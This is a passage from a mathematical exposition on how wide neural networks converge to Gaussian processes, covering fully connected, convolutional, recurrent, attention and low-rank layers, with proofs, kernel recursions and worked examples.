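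In general, from the second layer on, two units in the same layer exceed thresholds of the same sign together at least as often as independent units would, and thresholds of opposite signs at most as often (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021, *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*). This is because the units share a random scale, the size of the previous layer's vector of values, while their signs remain independent. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, two common measures of rank correlation, are therefore exactly zero and don't detect the dependence. In the paper's simulations with ReLU layers of 2, 5 and 10 units, the dependence shrank as the layers became wider.

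*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that different outputs of a finite network also remain dependent in the posterior.

### Sending the widths to infinity one at a time

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoid the dependence by taking a sequential limit. They first let $n_1 \to \infty$ with the other widths fixed. The second-layer pre-activations become jointly Gaussian with zero covariance between units, so they become independent. The terms of $z^{(3)}$ are then independent and identically distributed, and the ordinary central limit theorem applies as $n_2 \to \infty$. Repeating this for each layer gives a Gaussian process whose kernel follows the recursion

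$$K^{(l+1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, E[\varphi(u)\varphi(u')],$$

where $(u,u')$ is a mean-zero Gaussian pair with variances $K^{(l)}(x,x)$ and $K^{(l)}(x',x')$ and covariance $K^{(l)}(x,x')$. The recursion starts from $K^{(1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x\cdot x'/d$. Each step needs only these three numbers from the layer before. For an activation function without a closed formula, Lee and colleagues compute the expectation once on a grid of variances and correlations, then interpolate.

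For ReLU units the expectation has a closed form. Let $u$ and $u'$ have variance 1 and correlation $\rho = \cos\theta$. Differentiating a Gaussian expectation with respect to the correlation differentiates both functions inside it:

$$\frac{d}{d\rho} E[\varphi(u)\varphi(u')] = E[\varphi'(u)\varphi'(u')].$$

The derivative of a ReLU is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones, so the right-hand side is the probability that $u$ and $u'$ are both positive. By the angle argument used earlier for the error function, this probability is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$. At $\rho = -1$ the expectation is zero, because $u' = -u$ and one of the two units is always off. Integrating from there gives

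$$E[\varphi(u)\varphi(u')] = \frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\right).$$

Cho and Saul published this formula in 2009, in work on kernels that imitate deep networks. Matthews and colleagues note that the recursion is correct but that Cho and Saul's argument for it is faulty, because they applied a feature map to its own output, which generally has a different dimension from the input.

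Now set $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$. Since $E[\varphi(u)^2]$ is half the variance of $u$, the variance $K^{(l)}(x,x)$ stays the same from layer to layer. Only the correlation changes, according to

$$\rho_{l+1} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta_l + (\pi-\theta_l)\cos\theta_l\right), \qquad \theta_l = \arccos\rho_l .$$

For two orthogonal inputs of equal length, $\rho_1 = 0$ and $\theta_1 = \pi/2$, so with one hidden layer the correlation of the outputs is $1/\pi \approx 0.318$. The table shows how this correlation depends on the number of hidden layers.

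| Correlation before the first ReLU | One hidden layer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ (opposite inputs) | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 |
| $0$ (orthogonal inputs) | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 |
| $0.5$ (inputs at 60 degrees) | 0.609 | 0.684 | 0.738 |

Each layer makes the outputs at different inputs more alike, and the correlations approach 1 as the depth increases.

### Why the order of the limits can matter

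A sequential limit takes the width of each layer to infinity before the next layer starts to grow, but in practice the layers often have similar widths. Matthews and colleagues point out that the recursion alone does not cover this case, because at finite width the inputs to a layer are only approximately Gaussian, and how fast they approach the limit might affect later layers.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let $G_1, G_2, \dots$ be independent standard Gaussians and let $U$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of them. Consider the terms $X_i = G_i + U/\sqrt{n_1}$. Their scaled sum is

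$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2} X_i = G + \sqrt{\frac{n_2}{n_1}}\, U,$$

where $G$ is again a standard Gaussian. If $n_1 \to \infty$ first, the shared part disappears and the sum is Gaussian. If $n_1 = n_2$, the sum is $G + U$ at every size, with excess kurtosis $-0.5$. Each term is nearly Gaussian and any two are nearly independent, but $n_2$ small shared contributions add up.

In a random network, the mean-zero weights prevent this failure by making the terms exactly uncorrelated. A proof for the simultaneous limit must still show that other forms of dependence do not accumulate. Some models have only a sequential result. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025), for example, takes the widths to infinity in a prescribed order and needs extra conditions to show that the order does not matter. The same question arises for tensor trains, which also multiply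 a chain of random factors.

### Letting all the widths grow together

Matthews and colleagues describe a growing network by width functions. A single index $n$ runs through a sequence of networks, and layer $l$ of the $n$-th network has $h_l(n)$ units. Choosing $h_l(n) = n$ gives layers of equal width, but the functions may also grow at very different rates, such as $h_l(n) = n^l$. The theorem requires that

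- every width function is strictly increasing,
- the weights and biases are Gaussian, with the usual scaling, and
- the activation function is continuous and satisfies $|\varphi(u)| \le c + m|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $m$.

The output then converges in distribution, on any countable set of inputs, to the Gaussian process given by the recursion. ReLU and sigmoid units satisfy the linear bound. Some such restriction is necessary because an activation function can turn a Gaussian variable into a Cauchy one. An earlier version of the result covered only ReLU units and particular growth rates.

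The proof goes through the layers in order. For one layer, fix inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and coefficients $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$, as in the Cramér–Wold argument. For a single unit of the next layer, with its bias left out, the combination is $n_l^{-1/2}\sum_j X_j$, where

$$X_j = \sigma_w\, \varepsilon_j \sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i\, \varphi(z^{(l)}_j(x_i))$$

and the $\varepsilon_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. The full proof also combines several units of the next layer, because the following step needs their joint distribution.

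The $X_j$ are dependent but exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. De Finetti's theorem states that an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it can be generated by drawing a distribution at random and then drawing every term independently from it. Here the values in layer $l-1$ determine that distribution. Given these values, the $X_j$ are independent and identically distributed because the units of layer $l$ use separate weights. To obtain an infinite sequence, Matthews and colleagues add infinitely many spare units to each layer. The next layer still sums only the first $h_l(n)$ units, so the spare ones do not affect the output.

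### The exchangeable central limit theorem

The theorem that they use comes from Blum, Chernoff and colleagues (1958), in *Central Limit Theorems for Interchangeable Processes*. It is easiest to understand for a single infinite exchangeable sequence with mean zero and variance 1. Let $M$ and $V$ be the mean and second moment of the randomly drawn distribution. Given that distribution, the terms are independent, so

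$$E[X_1X_2] = E[M^2], \qquad E[(X_1^2-1)(X_2^2-1)] = E[(V-1)^2].$$

If both expectations are zero, then $M = 0$ and $V = 1$ with certainty, and the ordinary central limit theorem gives the same Gaussian limit for each distribution in the mixture. Blum and colleagues prove the converse. For such a sequence, $n^{-1/2}\sum_j X_j$ therefore converges to a standard Gaussian if and only if the terms are uncorrelated and their squares are uncorrelated. In the earlier example of Gaussian terms with a shared variance of 0.5 or 1.5, the terms are uncorrelated but their squares are correlated, since $E[(V-1)^2] = 0.25$.

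In a growing network the sequence changes with $n$, so the squares need only become uncorrelated in the limit. For sequences $X_{n,1}, X_{n,2}, \dots$ with mean zero and variance 1, three conditions are sufficient:

1. $E[X_{n,1}X_{n,2}]$ is smaller than order $1/n$.
2. $E[X_{n,1}^2X_{n,2}^2] \to 1$.
3. $E|X_{n,1}|^3$ is smaller than order $\sqrt n$.

Blum and colleagues remark that each of the three conditions has a counterexample that narrowly violates it, satisfies the other two and has no standard Gaussian limit. For the first condition, one such counterexample uses the terms $G_i + U/\sqrt{n_1}$ with $n_1 = n_2$, which narrowly violate the condition because their covariance is exactly $1/n_1$.

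Matthews and colleagues adapt the theorem to sums of $h(n)$ terms instead of $n$, where the variance of the terms converges to some $\sigma_*^2$. The limit required by the second condition is then $\sigma_*^4$. They then check the conditions.

**The covariance.** It is exactly zero, because $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent with mean zero.

Expanding $X_1^2X_2^2$ gives products of four activation values, two from unit 1 and two from unit 2. By the induction hypothesis, the pre-activations of the two units converge to independent Gaussian processes. Since $\varphi$ is continuous, the products also converge in distribution. Their expectations converge too if the products are uniformly integrable, meaning that rare, very large values contribute negligibly to the expectation at every $n$. Because the units are independent in the limit, the limiting expectation splits into two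 factors and equals $\sigma_*^4$.

**The third moment.** It stays bounded as $n$ grows, which is more than the condition requires.

Uniform integrability and the third-moment bound both follow from a bound on the eighth moments of the pre-activations. Conditional on layer $l$, a pre-activation in the next layer, minus its bias, is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2 n_l^{-1}\sum_j\varphi(z^{(l)}_j)^2$, so its eighth moment is 105 times the fourth power of this variance. By the linear bound on $\varphi$, this is at most, up to constants, $n_l^{-4}$ times a sum of products of pre-activations from layer $l$. The number of products grows as $n_l^4$, so the factor $n_l^{-4}$ cancels the growth. An eighth-moment bound for one layer therefore gives a bound for the next that does not depend on the widths.

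The second condition is the one that deals with the dependence between units. For ReLU units with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, no biases and an input scaled so that $K^{(1)}(x,x) = 1$, the terms leaving the second hidden layer satisfy

$$E[X_1^2X_2^2] = 1 + \frac{5}{n_1}.$$

This tends to 1 as the first layer grows, whatever the width of the second.

### Finite networks compared with the limit

Matthews and colleagues also measured how close finite ReLU networks are to the limit. They drew 2,000 random networks, evaluated each at ten inputs in four dimensions, and compared the outputs with 2,000 samples from the Gaussian process. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages over a class of test functions. The discrepancy fell as the networks became wider and, at a fixed width, was larger for deeper networks. Networks approached the Gaussian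 process whether their layers had equal widths or grew or shrank towards the output (for example 50, 100 and 150 units, or the reverse), as the theorem predicts.

A second set of experiments compared the posterior predictions of networks with three hidden layers of 50 units to those of the Gaussian limit. Long simulations sampled each network's posterior, and the Gaussian formulas gave the limit's posterior. The two agreed closely on five of six data sets, which had between 3 and 100 training points. On a four-point version of the exclusive-or problem, the posterior means differed by 0.064 on average. The logarithms of the marginal likelihood, the probability that each model assigned to the data before training, differed by less than 1.

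The exception was a data set on the drag of yacht hulls, which had six input variables, the most in the comparison. On this data set, the finite network predicted clearly better than the Gaussian process. Fifty units is also few compared with other Bayesian studies of the time, which used up to 1,200 per layer. For the three largest data sets, the experimenters chose the variances by fitting the Gaussian process. The results therefore show that modest networks can be close to the limit on small problems, but they do not give a width that is sufficient in general.

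### Fixing the previous layer

A second method of proof extends the conditionally Gaussian argument from the one-layer case. Once layer $l$ is fixed, the pre-activations in layer $l+1$ are exactly Gaussian at any width, and different units are independent. At inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, each unit has the same random covariance matrix $S^{(l+1)}$, with entries

$$S^{(l+1)}_{ab} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_l}\varphi(z^{(l)}_j(x_a))\,\varphi(z^{(l)}_j(x_b)).$$

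It is enough to show that the last such matrix, $S = S^{(L+1)}$, converges in probability to a constant matrix $K$. The characteristic function of the output at the $m$ inputs is

$$E\left[\exp\left(-\tfrac12 t^\top S\, t\right)\right],$$

which then converges to $\exp(-\tfrac12 t^\top K t)$, the characteristic function of a Gaussian vector with covariance $K$.

The convergence of the matrices follows by induction. Let $F(S)$ be the matrix that one step of the kernel recursion produces from $S$, so that $K^{(l+1)} = F(K^{(l)})$, and split the error in the next layer into two parts:

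$$S^{(l+1)} - K^{(l+1)} = \left[S^{(l+1)} - F(S^{(l)})\right] + \left[F(S^{(l)}) - F(K^{(l)})\right].$$

The first part is new sampling error. Given $S^{(l)}$, the units in layer $l$ are independent, so $S^{(l+1)}$ is an average of $n_l$ independent terms with mean $F(S^{(l)})$, and the law of large numbers applies. The second part is the error inherited from the previous layer, which is small if $F$ is continuous and $S^{(l)}$ is already close to $K^{(l)}$. The first layer has no error because $S^{(1)} = K^{(1)}$.

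Lee and colleagues give a version of this argument in an appendix, replacing the distribution of each random matrix with its limit. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) gives the two-part estimate in full and requires only that the smallest width tends to infinity, so the widths can grow together at any relative rates.

For ReLU units with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, the calculation at a single input is exact. Each hidden layer multiplies the conditional variance by an independent factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n_l$. With two hidden layers and $K^{(1)}(x,x) = 1$, the conditional variance of the output therefore has mean 1 and variance

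$$\left(1+\frac{5}{n_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{5}{n_2}\right) - 1 .$$

This quantity goes to zero as both widths grow, in any order. It is about 0.10 with 100 units in each layer. If one layer stays at 10 units, the quantity remains above 0.5 however wide the other layer becomes.

The method can also work when the moment conditions fail. In a network with two hidden layers and $\varphi(z) = e^z$, the conditional variance of a second-layer pre-activation contains an average of variables $e^{2z}$ with $z$ Gaussian, and the exponential of such an average has infinite expectation. The output therefore has infinite variance at every finite width, and the exchangeable theorem does not apply. But the random covariance matrices still converge in probability, so the output converges to a Gaussian process with finite variance. The finite networks' covariances do not exist, so the limiting kernel is not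 their limit.

*Deep Stable neural networks* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2021) proves that, for stable weights of infinite variance, growing the layer widths sequentially or simultaneously leads to the same stable process, although its bound on the speed of convergence is worse for simultaneous growth. All these results keep the number of layers fixed. When depth grows too, the sequential and simultaneous limits can differ, as *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) recounts.

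### Non-Gaussian weights and convergence of whole functions

Hanin uses the same conditioning idea to prove a more general theorem. The weights may have any distribution with mean zero, the usual variance and finite higher moments. The activation function and its derivative must each be bounded by a polynomial, so $\varphi(z) = z^3$ is allowed. Hanin considers the sequential limit somewhat unnatural and of little use for studying finite networks, and attributes the narrower assumptions of Matthews and colleagues to technical complications in their exchangeability argument.

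Hanin first assumes that the weights after the first layer are Gaussian, then removes this assumption using Lindeberg's exchange technique. The technique replaces the last layer's non-Gaussian weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, one hidden unit at a time. Each replacement changes the output by order $n_L^{-1/2}$. When the expectation of a smooth test function of the output is expanded in powers of this change, the first- and second-order terms cancel because the means and variances match. The remaining error is of order $n_L^{-3/2}$ per unit, or $n_L^{-1/2}$ over all $n_L$ units. With Gaussian weights in the last layer, the output is again conditionally Gaussian. Its covariance depends on averages over the previous layer, which converge by induction to the same constants as in the Gaussian network.

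Hanin extends convergence from finitely many inputs to whole functions by showing that wide networks do not become arbitrarily steep. On any compact set of inputs, and for any probability below 1, a single bound on the size of the network's output and its slope holds with at least that probability at every width. This excludes ever narrower spikes like those in the earlier counterexample.

Later papers extend these results. Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, bounds the error for non-Gaussian weights when the widths grow at arbitrary relative rates. *Wide neural networks with general weights* makes explicit how such bounds depend on the depth and other settings. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) proves that convolutional networks converge as whole functions.

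As in the one-layer case, universality does not extend to the first-layer weights, because each first-layer unit sums over a fixed number of input coordinates. For example, consider ReLU units without biases and the orthogonal inputs $x = (1,1)$ and $x' = (1,-1)$. If the first-layer weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are coin flips $\pm1$, then one of $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 - w_2$ is always zero, so $E[\varphi(w\cdot x)\varphi(w\cdot x')] = 0$. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ in the later layers, the outputs have correlation 0, 0.318 and 0.494 after one, two and three hidden layers. Gaussian first-layer weights of the same variance give 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605. Both networks converge to Gaussian processes, but with different kernels.

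The restriction on the output bias carries over from the one-layer case, and the distribution of the hidden biases affects the kernel. Hanin therefore assumes that all biases are Gaussian, but mentions that their variance could instead shrink to zero as the network grows.

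## Finding which dimension must grow in convolution, attention and low-rank layers

A fully connected layer can grow only in width, but other layers can grow in several dimensions. A convolutional layer has channels, positions and a filter size, and an attention layer has a width, a number of heads and a sequence length. Increasing a dimension produces a Gaussian limit only if it adds terms with their own weights. Increasing another dimension can add any number of terms that reuse the same few weights, and the output then stays non-Gaussian at every size.

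### Channels in a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image or a sequence. In one dimension, let $y_{j\alpha}(x)$ be the value of channel $j$ at position $\alpha$, with $n$ channels and $d$ positions. Channel $i$ of the next layer computes

$$z_{i\alpha}(x) = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} W_{ij\beta}\; y_{j,\alpha+\beta}(x).$$

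The weights are independent with variance $\sigma_w^2/(n(2k+1))$. They do not depend on $\alpha$, because every position uses the same filter.

A small network shows why the number of positions is the wrong size to grow. It has one input channel, filters of width 1, ReLU units and a separate output weight for each channel and position:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{nd}}\sum_{j=1}^n\sum_{\alpha=1}^d v_{j\alpha}\,\varphi(w_j x_\alpha),$$

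where all weights are independent standard Gaussians. If every pixel equals 1, the output given the $w_j$ is Gaussian with variance $n^{-1}\sum_j\varphi(w_j)^2$, so its excess kurtosis is $15/n$. If half the pixels are $-1$ instead, it is $6/n$. The number of pixels appears in neither formula. A single channel therefore remains far from Gaussian on an image of any size, although it contributes $d$ uncorrelated terms, because all of them share $w_1$.

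*Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) and *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes* (Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison, 2018) let the number of channels grow and keep the image and filter sizes fixed. Given the previous layer, different channels are independent. Values at different positions in one channel depend on each other, as do outputs at different inputs, but the multivariate central limit theorem allows this dependence.

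The kernel now needs two positions as well as two inputs. Let $K^{(l)}_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x')$ be the limiting covariance of the pre-activations in layer $l$, and let $u$ be a Gaussian process with this covariance. Then

$$K^{(l+1)}_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2k+1}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} E\left[\varphi(u_{\alpha+\beta}(x))\,\varphi(u_{\alpha'+\beta}(x'))\right].$$

The same offset $\beta$ appears in both factors because the weight at that offset multiplies position $\alpha+\beta$ in one sum and position $\alpha'+\beta$ in the other.

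### Covariance between positions, with and without pooling

A classifier must turn the values at all positions into a few outputs. One method flattens them into a single list and gives every channel and position its own output weight. Another, global average pooling, first averages each channel over all positions. Let $C_{\alpha\alpha'}(x,x')$ be the limiting value of $E[\varphi(u_\alpha(x))\varphi(u_{\alpha'}(x'))]$ in the last convolutional layer. The two kernels are

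$$k_{\text{flat}} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\sum_\alpha C_{\alpha\alpha}, \qquad k_{\text{pool}} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'} C_{\alpha\alpha'} .$$

The flattened kernel uses only covariances between activations at the same position. By the recursion, these depend only on same-position covariances in the layer before, so covariances between different positions never affect the output. A locally connected network, which has the same connections but separate weights at each position, therefore converges to the same Gaussian process as the convolutional network, which means that weight sharing has no effect on the limit without pooling.

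The two-pixel images $x = (1,0)$ and $x' = (0,1)$ are shifted copies of each other. With ReLU units and filters of width 1, the small network above has $C_{11}(x,x') = C_{22}(x,x') = 0$, because one of the two images is zero at each position. The flattened network's outputs at the two images are therefore independent in the limit. Pooling adds the term $C_{12}(x,x') = E[\varphi(w)^2] = 1/2$, which makes the covariance equal to the variance at each image, so the correlation is 1. If each position had its own weights, $C_{12}(x,x')$ would be $E[\varphi(w)]^2 = 1/(2\pi)$, and the correlation after pooling would be $1/\pi \approx 0.318$.

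Pooling also makes the kernel take more computation, because it needs $d^2$ covariances for each pair of images instead of $d$. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that computing their convolutional kernel for a pair of images takes about as much computation as one pass through the network with a single filter per layer. Their kernel for a 32-layer residual network, in which some connections skip layers, misclassified 0.84 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST data set.

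For pooled networks, *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* estimates the kernel by drawing $M$ random networks with $n$ channels and averaging the products of their activations. The variance of this estimate falls as $1/(Mn)$. The estimate also has a bias, small in the cases tested, that depends only on $n$, so drawing more networks does not remove it.

### Tensor programs

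Convolution reuses weights within a layer. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, reuses a whole matrix at every step:

$$h^{t} = W\varphi(h^{t-1}) + Ux^{t} + b .$$

The earlier method of conditioning on the previous layer fails here. Once the states $h^1, \dots, h^{t-1}$ are known, the products of $W$ with several vectors are known too, so $W$ no longer has independent Gaussian entries.

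Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, treats this and many other architectures together by describing a network as a short program. The program starts from random Gaussian vectors and matrices and builds new vectors by three operations:

- multiply a vector by a matrix,
- form a linear combination of Gaussian-type vectors (initial vectors, matrix products and their linear combinations), and
- apply a fixed function to such vectors, one coordinate at a time.

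The program may use the same matrix any number of times. Each matrix $W$ has independent Gaussian entries with variance $\sigma_W^2/n$. The initial vectors' entries may depend on each other within a coordinate but are independent across coordinates. The number of coordinates, $n$, grows while the number of operations and inputs stays fixed.

The theorem concerns averages over coordinates. In the slightly simplified form given by Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, it states that for any vectors $h^1, \dots, h^k$ in the program,

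$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^n \psi(h^1_\alpha,\dots,h^k_\alpha) \longrightarrow E\left[\psi(Z^{h^1},\dots,Z^{h^k})\right]$$

with probability 1. Here $\psi$ and the functions in the program may grow at most polynomially, in a sense that also limits their steepness. The variables $Z^h$ describe a typical coordinate. If two vectors are products $Wh$ and $Wh'$ with the same matrix, their variables are jointly Gaussian with covariance $\sigma_W^2E[Z^hZ^{h'}]$. Products with different matrices have covariance zero. Applying a function to vectors applies it to their variables.

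The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian matrix, given some of its products, splits into a part that these products determine and an independent Gaussian part. Reusing the matrix in a recurrent network therefore adds covariance between time steps, but the limit is still Gaussian. In Yang's example, a network reads two sentences, of seven and nine words, and its 16 outputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit.

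For the output to become Gaussian, these averages must converge and the network must also end with outputs of the form $v^\top y/\sqrt n$, where $v$ is a Gaussian vector, independent of the other weights and used nowhere else in the program. Given everything except $v$, the outputs are exactly Gaussian, with covariances proportional to $y^\top y'/n$, which converge to constants because they are averages over coordinates. Reusing $v$ can destroy the limit. For example, if $y = \varphi(v)$ with ReLU units and standard Gaussian entries, the output has mean $\sqrt n/2$, which diverges.

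The result covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, as well as pooling and skip connections. An extended version adds common normalisation layers and attention. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (Yang, 2019) allows activation functions that grow almost as fast as $e^{x^2}$.

*Tensor Programs I* excludes programs that use both a matrix and its transpose, because applying both to a vector can give a non-Gaussian result. For example, suppose $W$ has entries of variance $1/n$ and $x$ has independent random coordinates $\pm1$. Coordinate $\alpha$ of $W^\top Wx$ is then approximately $x_\alpha$ plus a standard Gaussian, so its excess kurtosis stays near $-0.5$ as the width grows. *Scaling Limits* permits transposes and computes the corrections they require.

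### Heads in an attention layer

In an attention layer, each item of a sequence, called a token, receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Let the tokens be vectors $x_1, \dots, x_s$ with $n$ coordinates. One attention head has random matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ and computes

$$p_{ij} = \frac{(W^Qx_i)^\top(W^Kx_j)}{\sqrt n}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{p_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{p_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^s a_{ij}\,W^Vx_j .$$

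The scores $p_{ij}$ measure how well tokens match, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1.

Each score is a scaled sum of $n$ products of two random projections, so it becomes Gaussian as $n$ grows. Its variance does not vanish, so the attention weights stay random. A head has only $s^2$ attention weights at any width, and all $n$ coordinates of $y_i$ use the same weights. Given the attention weights, each coordinate is Gaussian in the limit. Averaging over them gives a mixture of Gaussians with different variances.

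Suppose there are two tokens whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the entries of all matrices have variance $1/n$. In the limit, $p_{11}$ and $p_{12}$ are independent standard Gaussians, and a coordinate of $y_1$ has conditional variance

$$V = a_{11}^2 + (1-a_{11})^2 .$$

Integrating over the scores gives $E[V] \approx 0.637$ and $\mathrm{Var}\,V \approx 0.0162$, so the excess kurtosis is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)/E[V]^2 \approx 0.12$, even at infinite width. The softmax keeps it small. If the scores themselves were the weights, $V$ would be $p_{11}^2 + p_{12}^2$ and the excess kurtosis would be 3.

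The exchangeable central limit theorem does not apply, because the squares of different coordinates remain correlated. When two coordinates are scaled to variance 1, the expected product of their squares tends to $E[V^2]/E[V]^2 \approx 1.04$, whereas the theorem requires a limit of 1. Multiplying by another random matrix does not remove this correlation, because it sums coordinates that all share the same $V$.

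In *Infinite attention*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) obtain a Gaussian limit by letting the number of heads $H$ grow. Each head has its own matrices, and a final random matrix combines the heads' outputs. Given the tokens, the heads are independent, so the conditional variance is an average over heads and converges to a constant. In the two-token example, the limiting excess kurtosis is $0.12/H$.

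Their theorem sends the number of heads, the width and the dimension of the projections in the scores to infinity together. It assumes that the previous layer converges to a Gaussian process with independent coordinates and that the activation function satisfies the linear bound. Write $C_{jj'}(x,x')$ for the limiting covariance between a coordinate of token $j$ in sequence $x$ and the same coordinate of token $j'$ in sequence $x'$. With weight variances scaled to 1, the kernel between positions $i$ and $i'$ is

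$$K_{ii'}(x,x') = \sum_{j,j'} C_{jj'}(x,x')\,E\left[a_{ij}(x)\,a_{i'j'}(x')\right].$$

The expectation is over Gaussian scores, where $p_{ij}(x)$ and $p_{i'j'}(x')$ have covariance $C_{ii'}(x,x')\,C_{jj'}(x,x')$, and it has no closed form for the softmax. Hron and colleagues therefore also study attention that uses the scores directly as weights, which reduces the kernel to $C_{ii'}\sum_{j,j'}C_{jj'}^2$. In their simulation at width 1,000, the output of a single head departs visibly from a Gaussian, but the output of 100 heads does not.

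In Yang's theorem, a single attention head has a Gaussian limit because the scores are divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. If $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are independent, all scores then converge to zero and every attention weight converges to $1/s$, so the layer only averages its $s$ tokens. If $W^Q = W^K$, the scores converge to non-zero constants instead. But Hron and colleagues prove that no choice of constant attention weights reproduces the kernel of a convolutional layer for every input kernel. With the $1/\sqrt n$ scale, some distribution of scores can in principle reproduce it.

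Sakai and colleagues keep the usual scale and a fixed number of heads, and prove that the limit is the mixture described above. They first show that the scores converge to Gaussian variables independent of the limiting values of $W^Vx_j$. Averages over coordinates then converge to a conditional expectation given the scores. This expectation is still random, whereas the limit in Yang's theorem is a constant.

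In simulations with four tokens and two heads, the simulated distribution moved closer to the predicted one as the width grew from 16 to 1,024. At width 256, the prediction matched the histograms with one head and with 256 heads. The theorem covers a single attention layer, and extending it to several layers remains difficult.

Real models usually split a fixed width among the heads. The original Transformer had 8 heads of dimension 64, and GPT-3 had 96 of dimension 128. If the head dimension stays fixed, an attention score is a sum of a fixed number of products and does not become exactly Gaussian. Adding heads still makes the output Gaussian, because each head has its own weights, but the kernel then depends on the distribution of scores at that head dimension. Sakai and colleagues simulated attention with 1, 4 and 16 heads of dimension 64, and their infinite-width formula remained a close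 approximation.

### The rank of a weight matrix

Engineers reduce the cost of a layer by writing its weight matrix as a product of two thin ones. Let

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{rn}}\,UV^\top,$$

where $U$ has $r$ columns, $V$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns, and all their entries are independent standard Gaussians. The entries of $W$ are uncorrelated with variance $1/n$, as in an ordinary layer, but they are not independent. Applied to a vector $y$ of $n$ activations, the matrix gives

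$$z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\sum_{k=1}^r U_{ik}\,g_k, \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n V_{jk}\,y_j .$$

A low-rank layer contains a hidden layer of width $r$ with no activation function, so the rank must grow as well as the width. For fixed $y$, the $g_k$ are independent Gaussians and $z_i$ has excess kurtosis $6/r$, however large $n$ is. With Gaussian factors, the rank may grow at any rate, because the earlier theorems hold when all widths grow together and the identity function satisfies their conditions.

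Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2023), in *Beyond IID weights*, give conditions for a wider class of dependent weights. For a matrix with $n$ columns, they require that

1. reordering the rows, or the columns, does not change the joint distribution of the entries,
2. the entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$,
3. for every fixed vector $a$, the eighth moment of $\sum_j a_jW_{ij}$ equals $K\|a\|^8/n^4$ for some constant $K$, and
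4. for two different columns $j$ and $j'$, the quantity $(n^2/\sigma_w^4)\,E[W_{pj}W_{qj}W_{rj'}W_{tj'}]$ tends to 1 if $p=q$ and $r=t$, and to 0 otherwise.

With Gaussian first-layer weights and biases throughout, and an activation function that satisfies the linear bound, the network converges to the same Gaussian process as one with independent weights of the same variance. The proof again uses the exchangeable central limit theorem, and the fourth condition makes the squares of the terms uncorrelated in the limit. For the Gaussian product $UV^\top$, the quantity with all four row indices equal is $1 + 2/r$, which tends to 1 only if the rank $r$ grows.

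Their own low-rank construction multiplies a random orthonormal basis of $r$ vectors by a matrix with independent entries. They verify the fourth condition when $r$ is proportional to the number of rows. With a uniformly random basis, the condition holds whenever $r$ tends to infinity, so proportional growth is not necessary.

The theorem also covers block-sparse matrices, which are zero outside a set of blocks before their rows and columns are randomly permuted. The block size must grow. If every unit receives inputs from only $b$ units of the previous layer, the quantity in the fourth condition tends to $1 - 1/b$ when all four row indices are equal. The third condition is stricter. It bounds the eighth moment of a single entry, so $b$ must grow in proportion to $n$.

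Random orthogonal matrices are another intended example, but the proof has a gap for them. The proof shows that reordering the finitely many units leaves their distribution unchanged, but the theorem it cites applies to infinite exchangeable sequences. The squared entries in a row of an orthogonal matrix are negatively correlated because they add up to 1, which is impossible for the squared terms of an infinite exchangeable sequence. The Gaussian limit still holds, because a uniformly random orthogonal matrix turns a fixed vector $y$ into a vector of length $\|y\|$ with a uniformly random direction, and any few coordinates of that vector are close to independent Gaussians when $n$ is large.

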